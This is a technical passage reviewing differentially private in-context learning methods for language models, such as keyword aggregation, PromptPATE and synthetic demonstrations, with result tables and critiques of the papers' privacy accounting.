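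*Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Ngong, Reza and Near, 2026) averages the model's internal activations instead of its finished answers. The method runs disjoint groups of private image questions through an open model and records the output of its attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens). It clips these values, averages them, adds noise once, and inserts the noisy average whenever the model answers a query. The answers are post-processing of that average, so the number of queries is unlimited. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their photographs, accuracy at ε = 1 was about 50%, compared with 35% zero-shot and 55% without noise. The stated sensitivity is again half the worst case for replacing an example, because two vectors clipped to length C can be 2C apart.

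### Choosing words instead of sentences

Keyword aggregation needs no ready-made candidates. The model writes N answers as before, and the software counts how many of them contain each word. A private mechanism releases the K most frequent words. The model then gets a new prompt with the query and those words as suggestions, but no demonstrations, and writes the final answer. If the model is summarizing a new sting case, "sting" and "collapse" might appear in most of the 100 drafts. The name of the beekeeper's experimental drug would appear in at most one, so it has little chance of release.

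Running report-noisy-max K times would incur a privacy cost for every word. The joint exponential mechanism chooses a whole ordered list in one draw. If c₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th highest count and c(sᵢ) is the count of the word in position i of a list s, the list's score is

score(s) = −maxᵢ (c₍ᵢ₎ − c(sᵢ)).

For example, suppose the top counts are 80, 75 and 70, and a list has the first two words right but puts a word with a count of 20 in third place. The list's score is −50. The exponential mechanism draws a list according to these scores, with Δ as the score's sensitivity.

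Wu and colleagues' pseudocode sets the sensitivity Δ to 1, which is correct if a person's data can only add or remove a whole answer. In their summarization test, however, each prompt holds four examples, so changing one of them rewrites an answer. One word's count can then fall while another's rises, which makes Δ equal to 2, so the pseudocode's nominal ε of 1 is actually an ε of 2.

The mechanism also needs a list of possible words that doesn't come from the private data. For summaries, Wu and colleagues use the words of the dialogue the user wants summarized. This keeps private words out of the list, but it also leaves out useful terms that aren't in the dialogue.

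For open-ended questions they use propose-test-release, which needs no word list. It looks for a large gap between the K-th and the (K+1)-th highest counts. One changed answer can lower the first count by 1 and raise the second by 1, so if the gap is more than 2, the same K words come out on top in every neighbouring dataset. The software can then release exactly those words, though not their order, without adding noise to them. But the size of the gap depends on private data too, so the test itself needs noise:

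noisy gap = max(2, gap) + N(0, 4σ²) − t.

A separate exponential mechanism first picks a K that is likely to have a large gap. The software then releases the words if the noisy gap is above 2, and otherwise falls back on zero-shot prompting. The margin t is set so that a gap of 2 or less passes with probability δ.

The margin makes this test hard to pass. For one query at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ without subsampling, the noise has a standard deviation of about 9.7 votes and the margin is about 41. The gap must be about 43 votes for an even chance of passing. That is possible with 100 answers, but with 10 answers the gap can't exceed 10 and the test almost always fails. Subsampling reduces the required gap, but Wu and colleagues still found that this method improved as they raised the number of prompts from 10 to 100.

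In *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same test to systems that look up documents before answering, with one retrieved document in each prompt. They argue that keywords suit factual questions because the answers are short. Most reference answers in two standard question sets have one to four tokens, so the keywords are nearly the whole answer. For example, the answer to a question about who lives in Tokyo's imperial palace is "the Imperial Family".

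### How the two methods performed

Wu and colleagues tested both methods with 100 prompts per query. They used the open model OpenLLaMA-13B, with one demonstration per prompt, to answer questions about scanned documents such as invoices. They used GPT-3 Davinci, with four demonstrations per prompt, to summarize chats from the SAMSum dataset. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores from 0 to 100, which measure how many single words an answer shares with a reference answer. "One prompt" is ordinary in-context learning without privacy.

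| Task and method | Zero-shot | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Aggregation without noise | One prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, embeddings | 19.1 | 37.8 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 50.7 |
| Documents, keywords (propose-test-release) | 19.1 | 59.9 | 60.7 | 62.4 | 50.7 |
| SAMSum, embeddings | 35.3 | 38.2 | 39.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| SAMSum, keywords (joint exponential) | 35.3 | 40.0 | 41.2 | 42.4 | 43.3 |
| SAMSum, keywords (propose-test-release) | 35.3 | 38.5 | 39.7 | 41.0 | 43.3 |

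On the document questions, noise had almost no effect on the embedding method. Even without noise, the method scored 13 points below a single prompt, because the right invoice number has to be among the zero-shot candidates and this model's candidates were poor.

At ε = 1, the keyword method scored 9 ROUGE-1 points higher than the ordinary single prompt, largely because words that appear in many of 100 answers are more reliable than the words of one answer. ROUGE-1 also ignores word order, which helps the keyword method. On BLEU, which also rewards longer matching phrases, the keyword method scored 23.3 and the single prompt 24.0.

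Summaries were harder, and no private method matched one ordinary prompt. Aggregation without noise didn't match it either. The joint exponential mechanism did best of the private methods, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the ranking it releases along with the keywords. At ε = 1 it scored 3.3 points below the ordinary prompt, with about 0.9 points lost by passing the answer through keywords and 2.4 lost to noise.

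Increasing the number of queries had little effect on performance. At ε = 3, the joint exponential mechanism lost little performance up to 1,000 summaries. On the document task, the keyword method's performance stayed stable up to a million queries, partly because each query used only 100 of the 221,329 private examples.

### Mixing predictions one token at a time

Flemings, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private In-context Learning via Sampling Few-shot Mixed with Zero-shot Outputs*, return to the token-by-token approach. They try to make it affordable by limiting how far a private example can move the prediction away from the zero-shot one. For each token, their method works as follows:

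1. Draw four private examples at random. Compute the model's logits, its raw scores for every possible next token, once with each example and once with none.
2. Keep only the 100 tokens that score highest without examples.
3. Mix each example's logits ℓᵢ with the zero-shot logits ℓ₀ to get the distribution pᵢ = softmax(λᵢℓᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)ℓ₀), where softmax turns scores into probabilities.
4. Multiply the four mixed distributions, rescale the result so that it adds up to 1, and sample the next token from it.

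At λᵢ = 0 the private example has no influence, and at λᵢ = 1 it has its normal influence. The software picks the largest λᵢ, up to 1.5, that keeps the Rényi divergence between pᵢ and the zero-shot distribution within βα in both directions, where β sets the strictness. The method relies on the randomness of sampling for privacy and adds no noise.

In the tests, λ was usually lowest at the first token, where the demonstrations changed the prediction most. Once the model had written a few words, its predictions depended mostly on its own text, so the private and zero-shot predictions moved closer together. This is why the method can generate 50 tokens within the privacy budget when a general-purpose vote can't.

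Flemings and colleagues compared mixing with their own version of embedding aggregation, using a privacy budget of ε = 2 for 100 queries. On SAMSum with the small open model Gemma 2 2B, mixing scored 30.1 on ROUGE-L, which takes word order into account. Embedding aggregation scored 28.1, zero-shot prompting 21.8 and non-private prompting 30.4. Mixing's 2-point lead over embedding aggregation is no larger than the variation between runs, but it used five short prompts at each step instead of 100 prompts with four examples each. Mixing needs the model's full output probabilities, which commercial services generally don't provide.

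The privacy proof has a gap, however. It correctly shows that replacing one example changes that example's mixed distribution by a divergence of at most 4βα. It then applies a rule for independent draws, one from each of the four distributions, but the algorithm draws only once, from their rescaled product. Rescaling can magnify a small difference.

Suppose the zero-shot distribution gives two words 5% each and divides the other 90% equally among 98 words. One private example moves the two words to 6% and 4%, its replacement moves them to 4% and 6%, and the other three examples change nothing. Multiplying the four distributions gives the two words probabilities of about 57% and 38% with the original example, and 38% and 57% with its replacement. At α = 2, the divergence between these outcomes is almost nine times the stated limit, so the reported ε values are unproven. Limiting the probability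 ratio for every token would give a valid bound, but λ would probably be smaller and the examples would help less.

### What the private examples add

All of these results use zero-shot prompting, which needs no private examples, as the baseline. A clinic could also put public examples in its prompt, and *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (Joo, Koh and Jung, 2025) includes that comparison. The paper also proposes a method that combines public and private data. The model writes 100 answers from private examples and 100 from public ones, and the software converts all 200 to embeddings. A differentially private clustering algorithm then groups similar answers, adding noise to the choice of where to split the groups and to their sizes and centres. For each of the largest groups, the software takes the public answer nearest the centre. The model sees the top three,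 along with one public demonstration, and picks the best.

The candidates contain no private text, as with embedding aggregation, but here they come from prompts with relevant examples. The privacy setting is fairly loose because δ should be well below 1/n, and it is about two thirds of 1/n for the n = 2,600 private records.

Joo and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on ChatDoctor, a set of patients' questions and doctors' replies. The private examples came from one medical website, and the public-only baseline used four demonstrations from another. GPT-4o was the judge and rated answers from 1 to 5. METEOR is another measure of word overlap.

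| Method | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public demonstrations only | 21.6 | 17.0 | 28.3 | 2.75 |
| Keywords, ε = 1 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 19.1 | 2.58 |
| Clustering, ε = 1 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 25.9 | 2.82 |
| Private demonstrations, no privacy | 23.4 | 18.8 | 29.0 | 2.86 |

Keyword aggregation scored below the public baseline on all four measures, even at ε = 8. The doctors' replies are usually longer than three sentences and hard to reconstruct from a list of 40 noisy words. In one sample at ε = 1, the answer to a 27-year-old with palpitations suggested that nicotine might be the cause, although the patient hadn't mentioned smoking. Noise had probably added "nicotine" to the list.

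Clustering beat the baseline on BLEU and the judge's ratings but lost on METEOR and ROUGE-1. Even this mixed result overstates the value of the private data, because clustering also had 1,300 public examples from the same website. Both sets came from one sample of 3,900 dialogues, so four public examples should work about as well in a prompt as four private ones. The last row of the table is therefore a reasonable estimate of how ordinary prompting with public examples would score. Those scores beat clustering at ε = 1 on every measure, so a clinic with public data this good would have no reason to use its private notes.

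Private examples help more when the public data is worse. On SAMSum at ε = 1, the clustering method scored 36.6 on ROUGE-1 and the keyword method scored 35.1, while public demonstrations from another dialogue dataset scored 32.5. Some of that difference may come from format, since the other dataset calls speakers "#Person1#" and SAMSum uses their names. The clinic could fix a format difference like that with one line of instructions. The large gain on the document questions may have a similar cause, because the answer is always in the document the user supplies and the demonstration mainly shows what a short answer looks like.

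Private notes should be most useful when they contain information missing from the query, the model and public sources, but these methods can reliably pass on only what many notes support. A treatment pattern that recurs in hundreds of notes can influence the answer, while a fact recorded in one note should have almost no effect, even if it would help the next patient.

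## Public text labelled by a noisy vote

A clinic can also run its noisy votes before any user sends a query, and use the whole privacy budget to build a prompt that it then reuses. This requires texts that contain nothing private, such as questions from a public health forum. The model uses the private notes to label these texts by noisy vote, and the labelled texts become the demonstrations.

The approach comes from Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), which Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) developed for ordinary classifiers in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. They split the private data into 250 disjoint parts and trained a separate model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers voted on labels for public images. The researchers then added Laplace noise to the vote counts and trained a new model, the student, on the winning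 labels. Users query only the student. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a student trained on 100 noisy labels and a stock of unlabelled images reached 98.0% accuracy, compared with 99.2% for a model trained directly on the private data.

Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, switched to Gaussian noise and let the teachers decline to label an input on which they disagree. If n_j is the number of votes for label j, their Confident-GNMax method labels an input only when

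max_j n_j + N(0, σ₁²) ≥ T,

and then returns

label = the j that maximises n_j + N(0, σ₂²).

T is the consensus threshold, σ₁ is the noise in the check, and σ₂ is the noise in the vote. On MNIST, the new method supplied 286 labels at ε = 1.97, compared with 100 at ε = 2.04 for the old one, and the student's accuracy rose to 98.5%.

### Prompts as teachers

PromptPATE, from the 2023 paper by Duan and colleagues, needs no training, because a prompt with a private example in it can serve as a teacher. In the main experiments it works as follows:

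1. Draw private examples at random without replacement and write 200 teacher prompts with one example each.
2. Collect up to 500 unlabelled public texts.
3. Send each public text to the model 200 times, once with each teacher prompt, and count the votes for every label.
4. Add noise to the highest count and discard the text if the result is below the threshold.
5. If the text passes, add fresh noise to every count and attach the winning label.
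6. Treat each labelled text as a possible student prompt, and test how well the model labels the other public texts when it sees that one as a demonstration.
7. Release the student prompt that agrees most often with the noisy labels.

Step 6 uses the noisy labels because producing them has already used some of the privacy budget, and testing the candidates on private notes would use more.

The clinic can then reuse the student prompt without limit, by the post-processing rule. Labelling 500 texts takes 100,000 calls, as many as Wu and colleagues' ten-prompt vote needs for 10,000 queries. The company that hosts the model still sees the private examples in the teacher prompts.

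### An accepted text and a rejected one

For DBPedia, Duan and colleagues set T = 170, σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 20. Suppose the clinic uses the same settings with four departments, and the first public text is a forum post about swelling after a wasp sting. The 200 teachers cast 188 votes for allergy, 7 for dermatology, 3 for cardiology and 2 for neurology. The highest count is 18 votes above the threshold and the noise in the check is about one vote, so the post passes. In the vote, allergy leads every other department by at least 181 votes, while the difference between two noise terms has a standard deviation of about 28. The chance that another department wins is about 1.3 in ten billion.

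The second post describes chest tightness after a meal. It gets 110 votes for cardiology, 70 for allergy, 15 for neurology and 5 for dermatology. The highest count is 60 votes short of the threshold, so the software discards the post.

If one private note changes, its teacher may move its vote from the leading department to the runner-up. For the sting post, this raises the chance of a label other than "allergy" from 1.3 to 1.9 in ten billion. An attacker will almost certainly see "allergy" either way and learn practically nothing. The software did not label the chest post, but if it had, the same change would have raised the chance of the label "allergy" from 7.9% to 9.0%. The label would have given an attacker a real clue about the note, and it would also have been less reliable. Papernot and colleagues based their 2018 method on the fact that the labels that reveal least are also the most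 likely to be right.

### Results on GPT-3 and Claude

The next table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-3 Babbage, with δ = 10⁻⁶. "Best private prompt" is the best of 200 private demonstrations, used without privacy protection. "Matching text" means public inputs from the same dataset as the private examples. The last column uses public inputs from elsewhere: IMDb film reviews for SST-2, news from another source for AGNews, questions from the website Quora for TREC, and AGNews articles for DBPedia.

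| Dataset | Zero-shot | Best private prompt | Vote without noise | PromptPATE, matching text | PromptPATE, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 76.3 | 93.8 | 90.0 | 88.8 (ε = 0.178) | 87.2 (ε = 0.187) |
| AGNews | 62.0 | 78.2 | 72.8 | 71.7 (ε = 0.248) | 67.9 (ε = 0.258) |
| TREC | 40.7 | 58.7 | 57.6 | 52.8 (ε = 0.281) | 50.9 (ε = 0.293) |
| DBPedia | 44.2 | 85.6 | 81.6 | 80.3 (ε = 0.194) | 74.6 (ε = 0.203) |

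On DBPedia, news articles with noisy topic labels raised accuracy by 30 points, even though the task was to classify Wikipedia extracts. Accuracy levelled off after about 100 labelled texts, because the student prompt holds only one of them and a larger pool offers little more to choose from. *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) likewise found no improvement beyond a reported ε of about 0.3.

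With Curie, a larger GPT-3 model, the method reached 92.3% accuracy on SST-2 at ε = 0.147 with matching text, and 92.7% at ε = 0.154 with IMDb reviews. The paper's abstract gives 92.7% at ε = 0.147, which combines the accuracy of the second run with the ε of the first.

PromptPATE's gain over zero-shot depends partly on the baseline. Wu and colleagues measured 86.6% zero-shot accuracy for Babbage on SST-2, ten points above the figure here, so prompt wording and the processing of the model's probabilities make a large difference. Against their baseline, PromptPATE's 88.8% would be a gain of about two points.

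Stronger models also gain less. Duan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 teachers and up to 200 public texts on the first version of Claude, which returned answers without probabilities. Accuracy rose from 92.7% to 95.7% on SST-2, from 72.4% to 74.6% on AGNews and from 88.0% to 90.9% on DBPedia. Only TREC showed a large improvement, from 69.0% to 79.3%.

### An ε that depends on the data

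The reported ε values, which look remarkably low next to the 1 to 8 in most other work on private demonstrations, come from a data-dependent analysis based on the votes the teachers actually cast. A standard, data-independent analysis has to cover every possible set of votes, including ties.

The data-independent figure is easy to work out with Rényi differential privacy. A noisy label again costs at most α/σ₂². A consensus check costs at most α/(2σ₁²), since one note can change the highest count by only 1. If k public texts all pass the check, the total is

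ε = kα/σ₂² + kα/(2σ₁²) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1),

for whichever α gives the smallest result. The table applies this formula with δ = 10⁻⁶ and σ₂ = 20.

| Consensus check | 100 texts | 500 texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | ε = 4.0 | ε = 9.6 |
| σ₁ = 20 | ε = 4.9 | ε = 12.1 |
| σ₁ = 1, as in PromptPATE | ε = 103 | ε = 369 |

Nearly all of the 369 comes from the checks. With one vote of noise, a text on which exactly 170 teachers agree has a 50% chance of passing. If one note changes and the count drops to 169, the chance falls to 16%. With 20 votes of noise, it would fall only to 48%. Papernot and colleagues recommend much more noise in the check than in the vote, because the check runs on every input, including those without consensus. For MNIST, they used σ₁ = 150 for the check and σ₂ = 40 for the vote. PromptPATE uses less noise in the check than in the vote.

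The data-dependent analysis gives a discount for consensus. It first bounds the probability q that noise changes the winner:

q ≤ ½ Σ erfc((n_top − n_j) / 2σ₂),

where the sum runs over all the other labels and erfc is a standard function for the tails of the bell curve. A theorem then turns a small q into a small privacy cost. For the sting post, q is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. At α = 20, the cost of its label falls from 0.05 to about 0.00000006. The chest post would get no useful discount. In the original PATE experiments, this kind of analysis reduced ε from 5.80 to 2.04 on MNIST, and from about 26 to 8.19 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

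The discounted ε is a weaker guarantee because it compares only the clinic's actual notes with their neighbours, while differential privacy requires one bound for every pair of neighbouring datasets. If the clinic reruns the procedure next year and the new notes make the teachers disagree more, the same settings could give a much larger ε, and the clinic wouldn't know until it had counted the votes.

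The clinic also can't publish the exact ε, because it is calculated from the private notes, and a reader who knew all the notes but one could learn something about the last. Papernot and colleagues warned in 2016 that the value "should not be revealed". Their 2018 paper calculates how quickly ε could change as the dataset moves away from the real one, a quantity called smooth sensitivity, and adds noise in proportion. The noisy ε is safe to publish, but releasing it adds to the total. For MNIST, the expected total rose from 2.00 to 2.52, with noise of about 0.39 either way. Publishing the exact ε does no harm when the "private" data is a public benchmark, as in these experiments, but a clinic would need to add the noise.

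The ε values reported for PromptPATE also don't match what the 2018 paper's formulas give for the thresholds and noise levels in PromptPATE's appendix. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the last term of the formula above keeps ε over 0.194 unless α is at least 72, and at such a high α, consensus among the teachers barely lowers ε. Even if all 200 teachers agreed on one DBPedia text, labelling it would give ε ≈ 0.29 after the reduction for consensus, but the reported total for the whole run, including the checks, is 0.194. For Claude on SST-2, one unanimous label would give ε ≈ 0.13, but the reported total is 0.048. Either the printed settings are wrong or the accounting differs from the one the paper describes.

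The reported values are not a guarantee that a clinic could quote to its patients, but PromptPATE may still leak little. When nearly all teachers agree on every text, the chance of a different outcome is far smaller than δ, and a more direct calculation for that dataset could give an ε close to zero. Users also see only the one labelled text in the student prompt, while the accounting assumes that they see every label and rejection.

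A clinic that wanted a guarantee that holds for any dataset could drop the check, label only 100 texts and add more noise. By the same formula, noise of about 76 votes gives a total of ε = 1. A text with votes of 188, 7, 3 and 2 would still get the right label about 90% of the time. Labels on disputed texts would often be wrong, which would also make the choice of student prompt less reliable. Using more teachers would reduce both problems.

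### What the private notes contribute

Labelling uses little of the privacy budget when the teachers strongly agree. Duan and colleagues suggest that the teachers agree so often because they are all the same model with different prompts. If so, many labels mostly reflect the model's earlier training, and the private examples have little influence on them. The consensus check discards the labels that a private example would change.

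The experiments don't separate the two influences. A useful baseline would be a student prompt chosen in the same way from public texts that the model labelled zero-shot, with no private data. Duan and colleagues compare PromptPATE with zero-shot answers, the noiseless vote and the best private prompt, but not with this baseline. On DBPedia the private examples probably mattered, because the noiseless vote was right 82% of the time and the zero-shot model only 44%. For Claude on SST-2, where zero-shot accuracy was already 92.7%, zero-shot labels might have worked almost as well.

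An even simpler alternative is to pay someone to label the public texts. If accuracy levels off at about 100 labelled texts, a nurse could label enough forum posts in an afternoon, with no loss of privacy and probably with fewer errors than the vote. The vote is worth using when the right labels depend on something that only the private records show, such as an unwritten habit of sending certain cases to certain departments, or when nobody with the necessary knowledge has time to label the texts.

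Suitable public text may also be hard to find. The matching text in these experiments came from the same benchmark as the private examples, but clinics rarely have public text written in the style of their own notes. Using text from elsewhere lowered scores by 1.6 to 5.7 points with Babbage. Forum posts are a plausible substitute for short notes, but a hospital that wants to classify pathology reports may find nothing similar.

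The method also assumes that nobody has planted false examples in the private data. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, lists later refinements of the consensus check, such as PV-PATE, and notes that existing versions of PATE assume honest teachers. In PromptPATE, each planted example can control one teacher. If 40 of the 200 examples were planted to produce wrong votes, no correct label could get more than 160 votes, and the threshold of 170 would block nearly every text.

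### Longer outputs

Hanke and colleagues extended PromptPATE to summaries and other longer outputs with PromptPATEGen, which uses the private text generation method of Wu and colleagues. The model writes a different summary of a public dialogue for each teacher prompt, and PromptPATEGen privately combines these summaries into one. The dialogue and the combined summary then form a demonstration for the student prompt. PromptPATEGen does this for 100 public inputs and then stops using the private data.

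On SAMSum at ε = 8, with 100 teachers, the small open model Vicuna 7B scored 41.3 on ROUGE-1 and OpenLLaMA 13B scored 43.4. Wu and colleagues' method scored 41.2 with the much larger GPT-3 Davinci and 41.8 with GPT-4 Turbo. A reusable prompt did about as well as a private vote on every answer. But without zero-shot scores for the two open models, we can't tell how much of the quality came from the private dialogues.

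The method did worse on tasks that required an exact answer. In two tasks, the model had to pick out the director or the genre from a text about films. With 25 teachers, Vicuna's accuracy was 74.1% for directors and 41.7% for genres, and the larger OpenLLaMA did worse on both. Hanke and colleagues found that many wrong answers were close in meaning to the reference, such as "sci-fi" instead of "sci fi", or a single name instead of the director's full name. A demonstration that passes through private aggregation can lose the spelling and format of the original answers, and these tasks count an answer in a different format as wrong.

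In the document questions that Wu and colleagues also used, a document averages more than 900 tokens, so the student prompt had room for only one demonstration. PromptPATEGen with Vicuna scored 31.7 on ROUGE-1, while Wu and colleagues' method with OpenLLaMA 13B scored 60.7. The models differ, and PromptPATEGen scored higher on BLEU, at 26.6 against 23.9. Still, one demonstration, such as an invoice, is a poor guide to a collection with many kinds of document. Models with longer context windows have removed that limit, though each extra demonstration still adds to the price of every query.

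## Synthetic demonstrations written one token at a time

When a clinic has no suitable public text to label, the model can write the text as well. Tang and colleagues start with a label, such as allergy, and have the model write a new note guided by real allergy notes. Each token comes from a noisy average over many prompts, so no single real note influences the result much. The new note and its label then go into the prompt as a demonstration.

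### How the model writes one token

The software repeats these steps for every token of the new note:

1. Draw M × N private notes with the chosen label at random, and split them into M disjoint subsets of N notes each.
2. Write one prompt per subset, with an instruction to produce a text for the label, the N notes, and the new note as far as it goes.
3. Get the model's probabilities for the next token from each of the M prompts.
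4. Run one more prompt without any private notes, and keep only its 100 most likely tokens. Set all other tokens to zero in the M private distributions and rescale each distribution to add up to 1.
5. Add up the M distributions, add Gaussian noise to each of the 100 totals, and append the token with the highest noisy total.

The note ends when the model produces its end marker or reaches a maximum length, which was 100 tokens for news articles. If p_i(j) is the probability of token j from prompt i, and S is the set of 100 tokens, then

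next token = the j in S that maximises Σᵢ p_i(j) + N(0, 2σ²).

Suppose the clinic uses ten prompts with two notes each and σ = 0.51, the settings for AGNews at ε = 1. The noise on each total has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.51, about 0.72. The note so far reads "Patient collapsed after a wasp". Across the ten prompts, the probabilities add up to 7.5 for "sting", 1.2 for "nest", 0.6 for "attack" and 0.7 for the other 97 tokens combined. "Sting" leads by 6.3, and the difference between two noise values has a standard deviation of only about 1.02, so "sting" is practically certain to win. If one of the prompts contains the beekeeper's note, replacing that note can change each total by at most 1, which is too little to matter here.

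After "The patient is a", the totals might be 4.9 for "woman" and 4.6 for "man". With noise added, "woman" is chosen only about 62% of the time, but either word makes a good note. The noise does more harm where many continuations are plausible and no total reaches 1, as with a patient's occupation. The largest of 100 noise values averages about 1.8, so the chosen token is often one that hardly any prompt supported. The noise also protects unusual details, such as the name of the beekeeper's experimental drug. That name could get a total of about 1 from the one prompt that contains it, and only if its tokens were among the 100 that the model considers likely without private data.

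Step 4 limits the harm, because all 100 candidates at least fit the sentence. If all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary were candidates, the largest noise value would average about 3.1, and most of the possible winners would be nonsense. Tang and colleagues tested the restriction on the task of finding the director's name in a question about a film. With five prompts of four examples each, accuracy was 65.1% with the restriction and 5.7% without it. With 80 prompts of one example each, the totals were large enough to stand out from the noise, and the restriction made little difference.

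### The privacy accounts

The sensitivity is √2, as it is for a vote, because changing one note can at most move all of one prompt's probability from one token to another. The noise alone gives weak protection. With σ = 0.51, a single token computed from a fixed set of 20 articles would have an ε of about 9.

The guarantee is much stronger because the software draws new articles for every token. AGNews has 30,000 training articles per label, so each has a 1 in 1,500 chance of being among the 20 used for a given token, and about a 6% chance of being used in a text of 100 tokens. Amplification by subsampling turns this into a small privacy loss per token, and numerical composition over 100 tokens gives a total of ε = 1. A clinic with 2,000 allergy notes would use each note 15 times as often and would need more noise for the same ε. Privacy loss also grows with the length of the text. Ngong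 and colleagues see this as a main limitation of methods that protect tokens, especially for images, since one image can take up hundreds of tokens.

Writing four demonstrations doesn't use more of the privacy budget than writing one if each has a different label, because each then draws on a separate part of the data and a given note can influence only one of them. The film questions have no fixed list of labels, so all four demonstrations draw on the same pool, and the noise has to be large enough to cover the tokens of all four.

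Once the demonstrations are finished, the clinic can use them to answer any number of queries with no further privacy loss, by the post-processing rule. It can also generate them with a model it runs itself and send only the finished text to a cloud provider.

Tang and colleagues set δ to 1/n, which is too loose. They point out that a smaller δ raises ε only moderately, and describe the same AGNews run as both (1, 3×10⁻⁴)-private and (1.9, 3×10⁻⁵)-private. Both printed values of δ look ten times too large. With 30,000 articles, 1/n is 3.3×10⁻⁵, and a rough calculation from the noise settings gives a δ of about 3×10⁻⁵ at ε = 1 and 3×10⁻⁶ at ε = 1.9. In any case, the same run can be correctly reported with either ε, so comparing ε values between papers means little unless the values of δ are similar.

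The proof assumes Poisson sampling, but the experiments drew a fixed number of examples each time. Tang and colleagues call the two "approximately the same", but they can give very different privacy guarantees. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with realistic settings for private model training in which ε is about 1 with Poisson sampling and more than 10 with a fixed sample size. The gap is probably much smaller here, because a sensitivity of √2 already covers replacing one example with another. Still, the reported ε values are for a slightly different algorithm from the one that produced the results.

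### What the first tests found

Tang and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on GPT-3 Babbage with four demonstrations per prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. For the "self-written" column, the model wrote the demonstrations from the instruction and the label, without any private data. "No privacy" is the better of two results, one with real private examples and one with the same algorithm run without noise.

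| Task | Zero-shot | Self-written | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 47.9 | 68.0 | 64.1 | 71.3 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| DBPedia | 30.4 | 60.4 | 81.2 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 82.3 |
| TREC | 35.4 | 45.7 | 50.7 | 50.4 | 51.3 | 50.6 |
| Film genres | 17.2 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 54.4 |
| Film directors | 47.9 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 80.1 |

On DBPedia, private demonstrations at ε = 1 raised accuracy from 30.4% to 81.2%, almost as high as without privacy. Part of that gain reflects a low starting point, since Duan and colleagues measured 44.2% zero-shot with the same model and dataset. Noise made little difference on most tasks. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with ε, but most of the fluctuations are no larger than the variation between runs.

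With four demonstrations, the noise-free synthetic texts did better than real private examples on every task except the one about film directors. The synthetic texts may be clearer examples of their categories, because averaging over many prompts favours typical features. For instance, the DBPedia texts for "plant" and "animal" describe a small herbaceous perennial and a small, brown, furry mammal without naming a species.

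With more demonstrations, the lack of detail became a disadvantage. On DBPedia, real examples reached 84.8% with eight demonstrations and 85.7% with twelve, while private synthetic ones at ε = 4 scored 82.7% and 80.7%. Removing the noise didn't close the gap, so a larger privacy budget wouldn't either. The gap is probably there because the algorithm always takes the top token, so it keeps producing typical texts, and each new one adds less than another real example would.

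Romijnders and colleagues later ran the same code with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, at ε = 4. Adding synthetic demonstrations raised accuracy from 65.4% to 79.8% on AGNews, from 71.2% to 81.9% on DBPedia, and from 68.4% to 76.3% on TREC. Accuracy was 4 to 8 points higher with eight real examples than with the synthetic ones. The researchers didn't test self-written demonstrations, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the private data.

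### Demonstrations the model writes without private data

On AGNews, self-written demonstrations, which use none of the privacy budget, scored 68.0%, compared with 64.1% for private ones at ε = 1 and 69.3% without privacy. Private demonstrations scored higher at ε = 4, with 71.3%, but Tang and colleagues had tried 18 combinations of settings at that privacy level. The 71.3% came from using 20 articles per token, with two in each prompt. With one or four in each prompt, accuracy was about 65%. The lead over self-written demonstrations may therefore come from a lucky choice of settings.

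On DBPedia, the benefit of the private data depended on the model. The next table shows percent accuracy with four demonstrations for the four sizes of GPT-3, from smallest to largest.

| Model | Zero-shot | Self-written | Private, ε = 4 | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 26.4 | 31.3 | 66.0 | 74.8 |
| Babbage | 30.4 | 60.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 |
| Curie | 37.3 | 67.0 | 74.6 | 82.0 |
| Davinci | 38.6 | 90.4 | 87.2 | 88.9 |

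Using the private data raised Ada's accuracy by 35 points over demonstrations it generated on its own, Babbage's by 23 and Curie's by 8. Davinci did slightly better with its own demonstrations, and even real private examples gave it no advantage. It could already generate typical texts about a school or a village, since DBPedia's texts come from Wikipedia. Its zero-shot accuracy was only 38.6% because it also needed examples of how the task pairs a text with a label, and invented examples can show that as well as real ones.

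Zero-shot prompting is therefore too weak a baseline for judging what private data adds. At ε = 4, the private method raises Davinci's accuracy on DBPedia from 38.6% to 87.2%, but the model could have gained slightly more without any private data.

*Data-Adaptive Differentially Private Prompt Synthesis for In-Context Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with Llama-2-7B, a small open model. On AGNews, self-written demonstrations scored 61.4% and Tang and colleagues' method scored 60.7% at ε = 1. On DBPedia, the scores were 63.9% and 64.7%. Both differences were well within the variation between runs. On the film tasks, however, the private data raised accuracy from 52.3% to 72.9% for directors and from 13.6% to 31.2% for genres.

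A model is unlikely to guess the form of the film questions, which are lower-case trivia questions whose answers are phrases copied from the question. One example is about a "romantic comedy" starring Adam Sandler. News articles about sport, by contrast, look much the same in any collection.

Private data adds nothing when the labels have their ordinary meanings and the model can already write a convincing input for each one. This is probably true of sorting notes into allergy and cardiology with a strong model, unless the clinic has unwritten rules or its doctors use abbreviations the model doesn't know.

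### Adapting the noise to agreement

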